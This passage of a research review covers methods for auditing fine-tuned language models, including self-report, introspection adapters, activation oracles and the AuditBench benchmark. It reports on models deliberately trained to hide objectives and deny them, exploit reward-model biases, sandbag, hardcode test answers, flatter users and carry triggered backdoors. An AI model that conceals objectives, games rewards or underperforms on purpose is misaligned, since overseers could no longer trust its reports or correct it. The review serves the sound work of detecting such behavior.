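
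### What the probabilities leave out

Text extracted with CDD shows what the fine-tuned model writes when it imitates its training documents, but not whether the model would tell a user to bake at 450°F, apply that temperature in a related task or defend it when challenged. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixing web text into the training data weakened the trace much more than it reduced acceptance of the false facts in two of three small models. That study measured the trace in activations, but an auditor reading probabilities should expect the same mismatch and test belief separately by asking the model questions.

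Logits also don't show where a fact is stored, because they combine the contributions of every layer. Diff Mining and CDD can identify a subject, but unlike Zhong and Raghunathan's weight directions, they don't give researchers a part of the model to remove or restore to check whether the model depends on that fact.

Finally, these methods can miss facts that do not change the probabilities on the text an auditor uses. Kocher and colleagues found the belief about colors in Spanish answers only when they switched to multilingual text. The link between City 50337 and Paris would be even harder to find, because a model that has learned it may raise the probability of "Paris" only after the code, which ordinary web text and a vague opening would almost never contain. CDD might write the code if it drew out the training examples, which were questions about distances, but it would not necessarily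 name the city. Reisizadeh and colleagues' theorem about unlearned models allows a more extreme case, in which a model's activations carry information that has no effect on the next-token probabilities.

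## Can a fine-tuned model report what it has learned?

Methods that use a model's activations and probabilities produce token lists, directions or strange documents, which an auditor must then interpret. Asking the model would be simpler, if it could describe its own training. Some fine-tuned models can do this to a limited extent without being trained to, and researchers have trained small add-ons that enable other models to do it.

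### Naming a behavior from examples alone

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behavior without describing it. In one task, the model learned to choose risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. When the researchers asked it to describe its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". They call this ability behavioral self-awareness. It is a form of out-of-context reasoning in which the hidden fact is about the model itself.

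In a second task, the models learned to write insecure code. In the third, a game called Make Me Say, they had to get the other player to say a secret word without using it themselves. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three tasks on open models. They asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the replies that matched the training.

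| Task | Model | Add-on in every layer | Rank-1 add-on in one layer | One trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The last column shows that adding one vector to the activations can produce both the behavior and an accurate description of it. But many of the questions have only two possible answers, so these percentages mean little without the score of a model that had not learned the behavior. The closest test to that control used the vector from the other task. The risk vectors produced matching answers to 18–22% of the code questions, and the code vectors did so for 10–11% of the risk questions. The two kinds of vector were also nearly perpendicular, so the models do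 not seem to have a general direction for describing themselves.

Untrained self-report works less well when the behavior depends on a trigger. In the experiments on inferred facts, for example, Gemma could not report that it had a backdoor. Trying harder to draw out the behavior may not help either. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. The researchers tried ten ways of eliciting the behavior, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, but the replies pointed to the hidden behavior about as often in the models without it as in the models with it.

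### Preferences that common sense cannot supply

A model can describe itself correctly by guessing what an assistant would probably do. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of invented characters with random preferences. A character might care a great deal about a washing machine's noise and slightly prefer a higher price. The training data contained only the choices. After fine-tuning, the weights the models reported giving each attribute correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a skeptical review, the models' reports before fine-tuning correlated with those same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

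Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same task to study when accurate reports appear. Each character assigns a weight pᵢ between −100 and 100 to each of five attributes and prefers the option x with the higher value of

U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the limits of attribute i. The researchers infer the model's actual weights p̂ from its choices, and ask for its reported weights p̃ in a separate conversation, so that the model cannot look back at what it chose. The correlation between p̂ and p measures how well the model learned the task, and the correlation between p̂ and p̃ measures how accurately it describes its own choices.

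Researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 100 characters. All the models learned to choose well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report the random preferences. After the researchers tuned the training settings further, the 32-billion-parameter model reached a correlation of 0.82 on choices by step 1,000 but only 0.25 on reports. By step 3,000, it reached 0.92 on choices and 0.83 on reports. Because the researchers selected the settings partly for accurate reports, the result shows that the ability can emerge but not how often it does.

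Where a model stores its preferences seems to affect how accurately it can report them. When the researchers removed the LoRA add-on layer by layer, the late checkpoint lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the early checkpoint did. Qwen3-14B could not report its preferences accurately after ordinary fine-tuning, but its reports became markedly more accurate when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. One explanation is that the layers that put a preference into words can use it only if an earlier layer has already retrieved it. Feng and colleagues' account of two-hop questions likewise requires a fact to reach the components that use it.

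An auditor should therefore not take a denial from a small or briefly trained model as evidence that it learned nothing. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had learned the choices well, yet their reports ended up negatively correlated with those choices. The researchers cannot explain this result.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such models' self-ratings reflect this change. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then trained them again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers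 were and asked the models to rate themselves. Across 15 models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79.

Despite that correlation, the self-ratings understated how harmful the trivia models remained after the corrective training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' harmfulness rose from about 0.07 to 0.71 and fell to 0.43 after that training, while their self-ratings rose from near zero to 0.62 and fell to 0.14. Someone relying on the self-ratings would have concluded that the corrective training had nearly solved the problem.

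Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split among versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. They gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. To measure harmfulness, they sampled ten answers to each question and kept the most harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
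|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal data | 0% | 92% |
| Security data | 0% | 97% |

The insecure-code model also picked out its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14%. Models in the last three rows did rate themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model did, so the result depends partly on how the researchers asked.

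Weckauff and colleagues point out that even the accurate models may have no access to their own workings. Fine-tuning on dangerous medical advice may push a model towards playing a malicious assistant, which would describe itself as malicious. If so, the self-description and the harmful answers are both effects of that role, and fine-tuning can produce one without the other. Their preliminary analysis of activations fits this explanation, because the directions for harmful behavior and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model.

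### One adapter for many fine-tuned models

Since untrained reports are unreliable, researchers have tried training models to give better ones. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). They start from a single base model M and fine-tune many copies of it, M₁ to Mₙ, each with a known change. They then train one LoRA add-on, the adapter A, to make every copy describe its own change. With q for the question and yᵢ for the correct description of copy i, the loss is

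L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q; Mᵢ ⊕ A),

where Mᵢ ⊕ A is copy i with the adapter attached. The copies stay fixed and only A changes. If the adapter has learned a general skill, it should also work on a fine-tuned copy that it has never met.

In the first test, each copy learned to bring up a secret topic only after a trigger. One copy of Qwen3-8B worked basketball into its answers if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432" followed by other digits. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 such copies, trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. They asked "What topic were you trained on?" without the trigger, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

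On Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76. The same question scored 1.21 without the adapter, and another model scored 1.38 when guessing the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did about as well as a model guessing from 20 answers given with the trigger present. Its score was nearly the same when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. The adapter was trained only on rank-1 weight changes but also worked on higher-rank ones. On models whose weights had all changed, it did well for Gemma 3 4B and less well for Qwen3-4B.

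The second test concerned knowledge. Each copy was trained on 100 invented news stories that all expanded the same headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, without containing it. The adapter was trained on 8,760 copies and then had to produce the headlines for 100 others. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma 3 4B. This result is less impressive than the first test's, because the knowledge was easy to bring out. Every copy had learned to write its story in reply to "Please generate a short news story", and a simple baseline sent that prompt and had another model turn the story into a headline. The adapter beat this baseline because the baseline's headlines sometimes included details that were not in the original.

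The two adapters did not transfer to each other's task:

| Model | Adapter trained on | Score on hidden topics | Score on news headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Hidden topics | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | News headlines | 1.16 | 4.56 |

Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the trigger's three digits instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five models, while random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 cases. They suggest that finding a trigger is inherently harder because the model would have to work backwards from a circuit that only detects the trigger when it appears in the input.

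### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a larger model and a more varied set of behaviors. They usually use Llama 3.3 70B as the base model, and they made 682 fine-tuned models from it in eight categories. Some models always recommend the cheapest home, some downplay fire risks, and some answer math questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. In the "rare" category, only 6–15% of the training examples show the behavior.

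An adapter might learn to recognize accidental features of the training data, such as the constant trace that the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) reads. To make this harder, the researchers mixed ordinary chat into some of the training sets, rewrote answers that mentioned the behavior openly, and added examples that paired the wrong trigger with a normal answer.

Training has two stages. The first trains the adapter on the correct descriptions with the same kind of loss as DIT. An adapter trained this way often invents behaviors, so the second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), as some unlearning studies do. The researchers leave 10% of the fine-tuned models out of the first stage, because the adapter could have memorized the right answers for the models it trained on and would then make few of the mistakes that the second stage should correct. They have the adapter describe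 the held-out models and ask a language model to grade each description from 1 to 10. Each preference pair combines a description that scored at least 7 with one that scored at least 2 points lower. The correct description is also included with a score of 10, as are descriptions of unrelated behaviors with a score of 1.

The second stage improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behavior. Accuracy also rose with model size. With only the first stage, the share of correct reports on held-out models with familiar kinds of behavior rose from 37.7% for Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

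Those figures do not hold for unfamiliar behaviors. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to conceal a behavior, adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model reported the behavior correctly only 10.0% of the time after training on five categories, and training on more categories did not help. The adapter for Llama 3.3 70B did much better, describing the behavior correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models, and an agent that used it beat agents that used the other tools tested.

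Shenoy and colleagues also tried the Llama adapters on models from other research projects:

| Model under test | What the adapter reported | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained to exploit 52 biases in reward models | 16 of the biases over 100 questions | 2 without the adapter |
| Nine models trained to answer encrypted harmful requests | The missing refusals, among five guesses, in 57.8% of attempts | None |
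| Two models that deliberately underperform on tests (sandbagging) | Some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies | 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag |

The 16 biases include one that the original training had not taught directly, so the adapter can report something the model generalized to. But the model never stated that it was trying to score highly with reward models, the goal behind all the biases. The adapter had learned to report one behavior per model, and none of its training examples connected many behaviors to one aim. The adapter named about as many of the biases as Diff Mining had found related words for, and its full sentences are much harder to interpret generously than related words are.

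In the encryption test, the adapter reported that the models complied with harmful requests, but it never mentioned a cipher. One list of five guesses counted as a success with the correct guess in second place. The first guess, about downplaying medical emergencies, was something the adapter often made up.

The sandbagging result is the weakest of the three. Based on the percentages, one reply that claims sandbagging roughly doubles the odds that the model sandbags, which would raise an auditor's suspicion from 10% to about 19%. More replies would help only if the false-alarm rate were similar across models, and the researchers had no harmless Llama model to check this. The replies also tended to copy the adapter's training examples, describing a model that answers poorly on some subject unless the user gives a password, which neither of these two models did.

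### Confident reports of the wrong behavior

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters have a high false-positive rate. When they attached an adapter to the base model, many of the behaviors it reported came from the adapter's own training set. The choice of training models also changes what the adapter tends to report. Adding models trained on harmless roles, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, to the training set lowered the rate of correct reports on AuditBench's misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it biased the adapter toward reporting harmless behavior.

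Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the released adapter for Qwen3-14B on seven models with a hidden behavior and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, sampled five answers to each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five described the right behavior. The adapter got a hit on every question for a model that inserted French phrases when the prompt contained a bit of French. It got none for a model that answered entirely in French after a rare trigger, and at least 99% of its answers about that model confidently described some other behavior.

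The model that inserts French phrases was probably in the adapter's training set, which may explain the perfect score. When Kutsyk and Zieliński taught the same behavior with different LoRA settings, the hit rate fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Shenoy and colleagues found that size matters more than their other improvements, so the adapter for Llama 3.3 70B might be less sensitive to these settings, but Kutsyk and Zieliński did not test it.

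They propose training a separate adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. For a chosen layer, they average the model's activations on prompts from that data and subtract its average on ordinary prompts, which gives a direction v. They then train the adapter on general questions about the model's behavior, with a penalty of

max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

whenever the activation h during the answer does not point far enough along v. Another penalty keeps the model describing the behavior in English, since pushing towards v alone can make it answer in French instead of mentioning French.

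This adapter averaged a 66% hit rate, against 39% for the introspection adapter, and invented behaviors in 29% of all answers, against 59%. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the new method, although six independent raters mostly confirmed the ranking. The method needs the fine-tuning data, so it suits a developer checking its own model better than an outsider who has only the weights.

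Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the adapter on five checkpoints of the model that answers in French. The hit rate was at most 8% before the trigger worked reliably and above 50% once it did. This suggests that the adapter does more than paraphrase the fine-tuning data, since otherwise it would work equally well on a model that had seen the data but not yet learned from it.

### Introspection or a trained decoder?

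Calling these reports introspection implies that the model has privileged access to itself. An accurate report does not show that it does, because an outside observer may be able to get the same information. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network to classify what a LoRA add-on does from its weights alone, without running the base model.

Introspection adapters cannot work quite like that network. Write W₀ for a weight matrix of the base model, Δ for the fine-tuning change and A for the adapter's change. For an activation h, the combined model computes

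(W₀ + Δ + A)h = W₀h + Δh + Ah.

The adapter's term, Ah, depends on h and does not take Δ as an input, so it can respond to the fine-tuning only through activations that the fine-tuned layers have already changed. The constant shift that ADL measures on unrelated text would be one such change, and a DIT adapter could succeed by learning to put that shift into words. This would also explain why it found topics but not triggers. The shift reflects what the model tends to write, while a trigger affects activations mainly when it appears in the prompt. Petrowitsch and colleagues recovered triggers by examining weight changes directly, so the weights can contain this information even when an adapter cannot report it. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapters mainly interpret weights or activations.

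Some evidence suggests that the adapter brings out an ability the model already has. Shenoy and colleagues replaced the full adapter for Qwen3-14B with one vector added at a single layer, and correct reports were 2.4 times as frequent as without the vector. A rank-1 adapter at one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Neither has much capacity to store its own decoder. In one model trained to add caution labels to its sentences, the logit lens showed words about hazards in the middle layers even without the adapter, but they faded before the output unless the adapter was present, in which case they lasted to the final layer.

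The researchers also tested whether an adapter can report behavior that was already in its base model. They used an AuditBench model as the base, made further fine-tuned copies of it and trained an adapter to describe only the further changes. When attached to that base model, the adapter described the concealed behavior in 8% of replies for one behavior and 10% for another. The rates were 22% and 26% when the same behaviors came from fine-tuning added after the adapter was trained. An adapter that decoded only differences from the base should describe neither behavior in the first case. However, the comparison figure of 0% comes from questioning the model without an adapter. A better baseline would be how often the adapter describes those behaviors in models that lack them.

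*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises a further objection, which applies even to the studies with random preferences. Fine-tuning might store a fact such as "this character dislikes noise" alongside the habit of choosing quiet machines. An accurate report would then be a matter of recalling that fact, like naming a capital city. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view of the risk experiments, arguing that a model must use privileged access to its own internals to describe itself as risk-seeking. It cites the finding that a single vector can produce both the behavior and the description. But that vector might make the model represent risk more strongly, which would affect its choices and its words without the model observing anything about itself.

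Atkinson and colleagues propose a test of whether a model's reports and behavior have a common cause. They estimate how much each part of a LoRA add-on contributes to the model's choices and to its reports, then compute the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. The similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. They also kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

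All the accurate models were built on one frozen checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on another, so the test may partly detect which checkpoint a model was built on. The two groups' scores also overlap, so a low score for one model is weak evidence. Running this test on a model with an introspection adapter would help show whether its reports depend on the same parts of Δ as the behavior they describe. For now, the adapters look like decoders that use the model's own layers to put a fine-tuning trace into words, and Shenoy and colleagues claim no more than that.

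### Self-report beside a comparison of internals

For an auditor, the main advantage of self-report is that it gives specific claims to test. "I add errors when asked to fix spelling" can be tested with a few prompts, whereas a Patchscope list with "Culinary" at the top only suggests a subject. Building the first adapter takes hundreds or thousands of labeled models, but using it to check another fine-tuned copy only requires asking it questions. Shenoy and colleagues found that training on 40% of the behaviors in each category gave the same AuditBench performance as training on all of them, so building an adapter could take fewer labeled models.

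An introspection adapter works only on models derived from the same base model, and the auditor must be able to attach it. ADL also needs the base model, but it requires no labeled examples or training. Errors are also easier to miss in a self-report, because an invented behavior reads as fluently as a real one. Kassem and colleagues found no consistent differences when they applied their crosscoder to identical models, whereas an unchanged base model with an introspection adapter attached still reports behaviors. As a control, auditors can ask the base model the same questions with the adapter attached and discount any claim that also appears there.

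Auditors can also use self-report to check a guess from another method. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter partly on yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a given behavior, and it answered them with over 90% accuracy. An auditor who had found "Kotlin" with Diff Mining could ask such an adapter whether the model has specific habits in Kotlin code.

There is much less evidence that models can report facts they have learned than that they can report learned behaviors. Among these experiments, only DIT's news test required a model to summarize what it had learned about the world, and that adapter failed on hidden topics. None of the eight categories used to train the introspection adapters consists of models with false beliefs. An adapter meant to report that a model believes cakes bake at 450°F would probably need training on models with other implanted facts.

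## Which methods find what a model was trained to conceal?

A developer or an attacker can train a model to deny what it has learned, which makes its denials poor evidence. To test which auditing methods still work, researchers give a model a known secret, train the model not to admit it, and count how often an auditor with a particular set of tools finds it.

### A hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

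Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. They trained Llama on the original study's synthetic documents, which describe 52 biases of reward models and credit the discovery to an invented Oxford study.
2. They sampled several answers to each of many ordinary prompts and scored each answer by how many of the biases it exploited. Using direct preference optimization (DPO), they trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. They left out any data that involved five of the biases.
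3. They had another model try to extract a confession, then used DPO to favor replies that concealed the objective over replies that revealed it.

Concealment is part of the objective, because one of the 52 biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws caused by training. A model that pursues high scores therefore has a reason to deny that it does. The rebuilt model also exploited the five biases missing from the second stage, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

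Before the third stage, the model's explanations attributed its habit of giving odds alongside percentages to a reward-model bias. Afterward, they described the format as helpful. Confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the model generating the questions had been given the secret.

Auditors can also sample from a model outside its role as an assistant, for example by having it write the user's side of a conversation or continue a third-person description of its own behavior. In the original study, the first approach revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. Both essentially failed on the rebuilt model after the third stage. The two models have the same objective, but the original was trained with reinforcement learning where the rebuilt one used DPO, so how well a method works can depend on training details that an auditor would not know.

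Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama to examine the model's activations. One feature was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended movies or quoted a country's population in parentheses, and also on the synthetic documents. Because such different habits share this feature, it is a clue to their common cause, which the introspection adapter in the previous section never stated. In the original Llama, however, the feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor reading its usual description might not have thought of reward models. The researchers already knew what to look for and did not run an audit, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped in one.

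*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated auditor that also tried the original game, using chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. If runs succeeded independently, at least one run in a group of four would succeed 43% of the time, so the improvement may come mostly from more attempts.

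Some concealed properties are harder to find. Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapters on two sandbagging models from another auditing game, where none of ten detection methods had reliably identified them.

### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep simpler secrets, which makes it easier to see why a method works or fails. They used three settings:

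- In the Taboo game, Gemma 2 9B hints at a secret word, such as "gold", that never appears in the training data.
- In the gender setting, Gemma learns to answer as if every user were a woman, or as if every user were a man. When a user asks how much iron they need, one version recommends 18 mg a day and the other 8 mg. Both decline to say what the user's gender is.
- In the encoded-instruction setting, Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction that arrives in the prompt in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and does not reveal what the instruction says.

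The auditor was a smaller model, because people may one day have to audit models more capable than any they can trust. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and showed it one exchange with the secret-keeping model. The auditor then had one guess at the secret, or five if the secret was the encoded instruction.

Some auditors also received a reading of the model's activations. The tools for this were the logit lens, a list of the tokens whose embeddings lay closest to an activation, and two descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, one in sentences and the other in tokens. Other auditors could sample new text from the model, either by writing the start of its answer or by having it write the user's next message. These two sampling methods don't need access to activations, but many chat services don't allow them.

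For each row, the table compares the best internal tool with the best method that uses only outputs. Scores run from 0 to 100. For the encoded instruction, they measure how close the auditor's best guess came to the real instruction, not the percentage of correct guesses.

| Secret | What the user asks | Exchange only | Best internal tool | Best output method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | For a hint | 42.1 | 85.1 | Not tested |
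| Taboo word | For the secret | 1.1 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| User's gender | Ordinary questions | 51.8 | 85.4 | Not tested |
| User's gender | For the secret | 50.5 | 87.0 | 97.7 |
| Encoded instruction | Ordinary questions | 23.7 | 48.8 | Not tested |
| Encoded instruction | For the secret | 13.4 | 52.2 | 96.8 |

When users asked for the secret, having the model write the user's next message gave the best result in all three settings. One explanation is that training taught the model to keep the secret when it speaks as the assistant, and that this does not fully carry over to when it writes as the user.

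The column for internal tools somewhat overstates their usefulness, because no single tool was best throughout, and an auditor who did not know the answer would not know which tool's results to trust. Written descriptions of the features worked best for gender. For the encoded instruction, when users asked ordinary questions, the auditor guessed slightly worse with these descriptions than with the exchange alone.

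### Why a refusal may leave nothing to read

The biggest drop in the table is for the Taboo word, where the best internal score falls from 85 to 4. Both rows use the same model but different requests. To give a useful hint about gold, the model has to draw on the word somewhere in its activations. It can refuse without doing so, because "I can't reveal the word" is correct whatever the word is. Cywiński and colleagues explain the poor results this way, and they found the secret in the activations for only a fraction of the refusals.

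The activations still indicated the user's gender while the model was declining to answer, unlike with the secret word. Perhaps asking about the user's gender activates what the model has learned about it, whereas demanding a secret word does not activate any particular word.

Anyone reading activations should therefore choose prompts that make the model use the secret. With Taboo, the auditor can simply ask for a hint. Choosing such prompts is much harder if the auditor doesn't know what the secret is for.

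The output methods did badly on Taboo for another reason. Fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the secret word's English token, so the model avoided it even when writing as the user. The methods worked notably better when the researchers had the model give the word in another language.

In an earlier draft, internal methods did much better on Taboo, but Cywiński and colleagues concluded that those models were unrealistically easy to read. The Taboo and gender datasets contained only a few hundred examples that introduced the secret, and nothing unrelated to it. As a result, the models' activations were biased toward the secret on any input, much like the constant shift that the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) detects. The researchers retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related chat, and the table shows results for these versions.

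### Activation oracles

A logit-lens reading is a list of tokens, and someone still has to interpret it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in plain language. Their oracle is a copy of the base model with a LoRA add-on. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the activations under study go in at those tokens. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder after its second layer and v is the vector to interpret, the researchers replace h with

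h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

This scales v to the same length as h, so vectors from different sources enter at comparable strength. It also discards the length of v, so if v is a difference between two models' activations, the oracle cannot distinguish a large difference from a negligible one.

The oracle trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the system prompt the model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some were requests for the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. All the activations came from the base model. The researchers then used the oracle, without further training, on fine-tuned versions of that model, so it had to describe content it had never seen in training.

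On the secret-keeping models, the oracle was asked about the secret using activations recorded while users demanded it. It found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best output method on Taboo and gender. On the encoded instruction, it fell far below the 97% that Cywiński and colleagues reached by having the model write the user's message.

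A test on ordinary facts is closer to the problem of implanted beliefs. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, with details such as a favorite food. They then showed each model only a sentence with the person's name and asked the oracle for the details. The oracle averaged about 14% accuracy on three open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained oracle, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the fine-tuned open models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people. Asking a model directly can therefore work much better than asking an oracle about its activations when nothing stops the model from answering.

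The models scored near chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. This suggests that their knowledge was brittle, and the activations for a name may not have contained much for an oracle to find.

Oracles often answer wrongly, and their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes problems including hallucination, vagueness and text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that. An auditor would then learn nothing beyond what the text already shows. The biography test guards against text inversion by giving the model only a name, but the encoded-instruction test puts the instruction in the prompt, so an oracle could in principle recover the encoded text and decode it.

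### AuditBench and its ranking

AuditBench lets researchers compare many tools on the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some of these behaviors are obvious, such as flattering every user, while others appear only in certain settings, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

They used two methods to instill each behavior. Some models trained on 3,000 chats that showed the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. Others trained on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional tests in which researchers had observed the behavior. Many of these models confessed readily. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a March 2026 post that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the chat-trained models on 9%.

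The researchers then trained each model against confessing, again in two ways. They collected conversations in which a model acting out the behavior admitted to it, then used another model to rewrite the replies without the admission. They trained one version of each model on only the rewritten replies, and the other also on the original confessions as examples to avoid, using Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). With 14 behaviors, two ways to instill them and two ways to conceal them, there are 56 models.

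The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one more tool. It made ten predictions at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them described the behavior. There were 16 runs per model for each tool. Ten predictions leave some room for guessing common faults such as flattery, so the best baseline is the agent that could only chat.

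| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer already begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

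The helper writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. In two-thirds of runs without the helper, agents that had the raw-text tool never used it.

These figures come from the current version of the paper. In the first version, about 11% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly used a user's message as the model's reply, and the models learned to invent replies from the user. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

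Shenoy and colleagues rank introspection adapters first, reporting 59% for an agent with an adapter, 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best internal one. The current AuditBench results give 58.0% for the best tool without an adapter, so the 53% seems to come from the uncorrected models. Even if both results came from the same models, 59% and 58.0% would be too close to tell apart, because with 896 runs per tool each rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The adapter may still be the best tool, but these results don't show that it is. It also needs access to the model's weights, which the raw-text method does not.

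### How the training changes the results

The raw-text method leads because of its results on the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those models with the milder training against confession and in 82.6% with KTO. A model that learned from documents readily writes more of them when the chat format is missing, as the cake models did for Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD). The gains on chat-trained models were modest and largely disappeared with KTO. On the 14 chat-trained KTO models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

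Internal tools follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. On document-trained models with the milder concealment, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On KTO models, they averaged about 3.5 to 4 points worse than chat alone. Activation oracles and one kind of steering helped most, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little.

One set of models is skeptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up. In the document-trained version with the milder concealment, the chat-only agent found this skepticism in one of 16 runs, an agent with the sparse autoencoder in eight, and an agent with the activation oracle in 14. The readings from these two tools pointed to AI governance, so the agent only had to ask about it. But an agent using raw text found the behavior in 15 runs, so the internal tools were not necessary.

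Other models praise researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. No internal tool helped to find this. The tools took their readings from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, which gave the models no reason to activate anything about Anthropic. The tools failed for much the same reason in Taboo, where a model did not need the secret word to refuse. When the agent had a model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. This succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the chat-trained one, both with the milder concealment.

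Agents can also fail to use the evidence a tool finds. One model cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features about programming-problem formats in this model, but agents still asked it generic coding questions. Steering toward honesty did more harm, because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have and agents followed these false leads.

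### Which of these tools use the base model?

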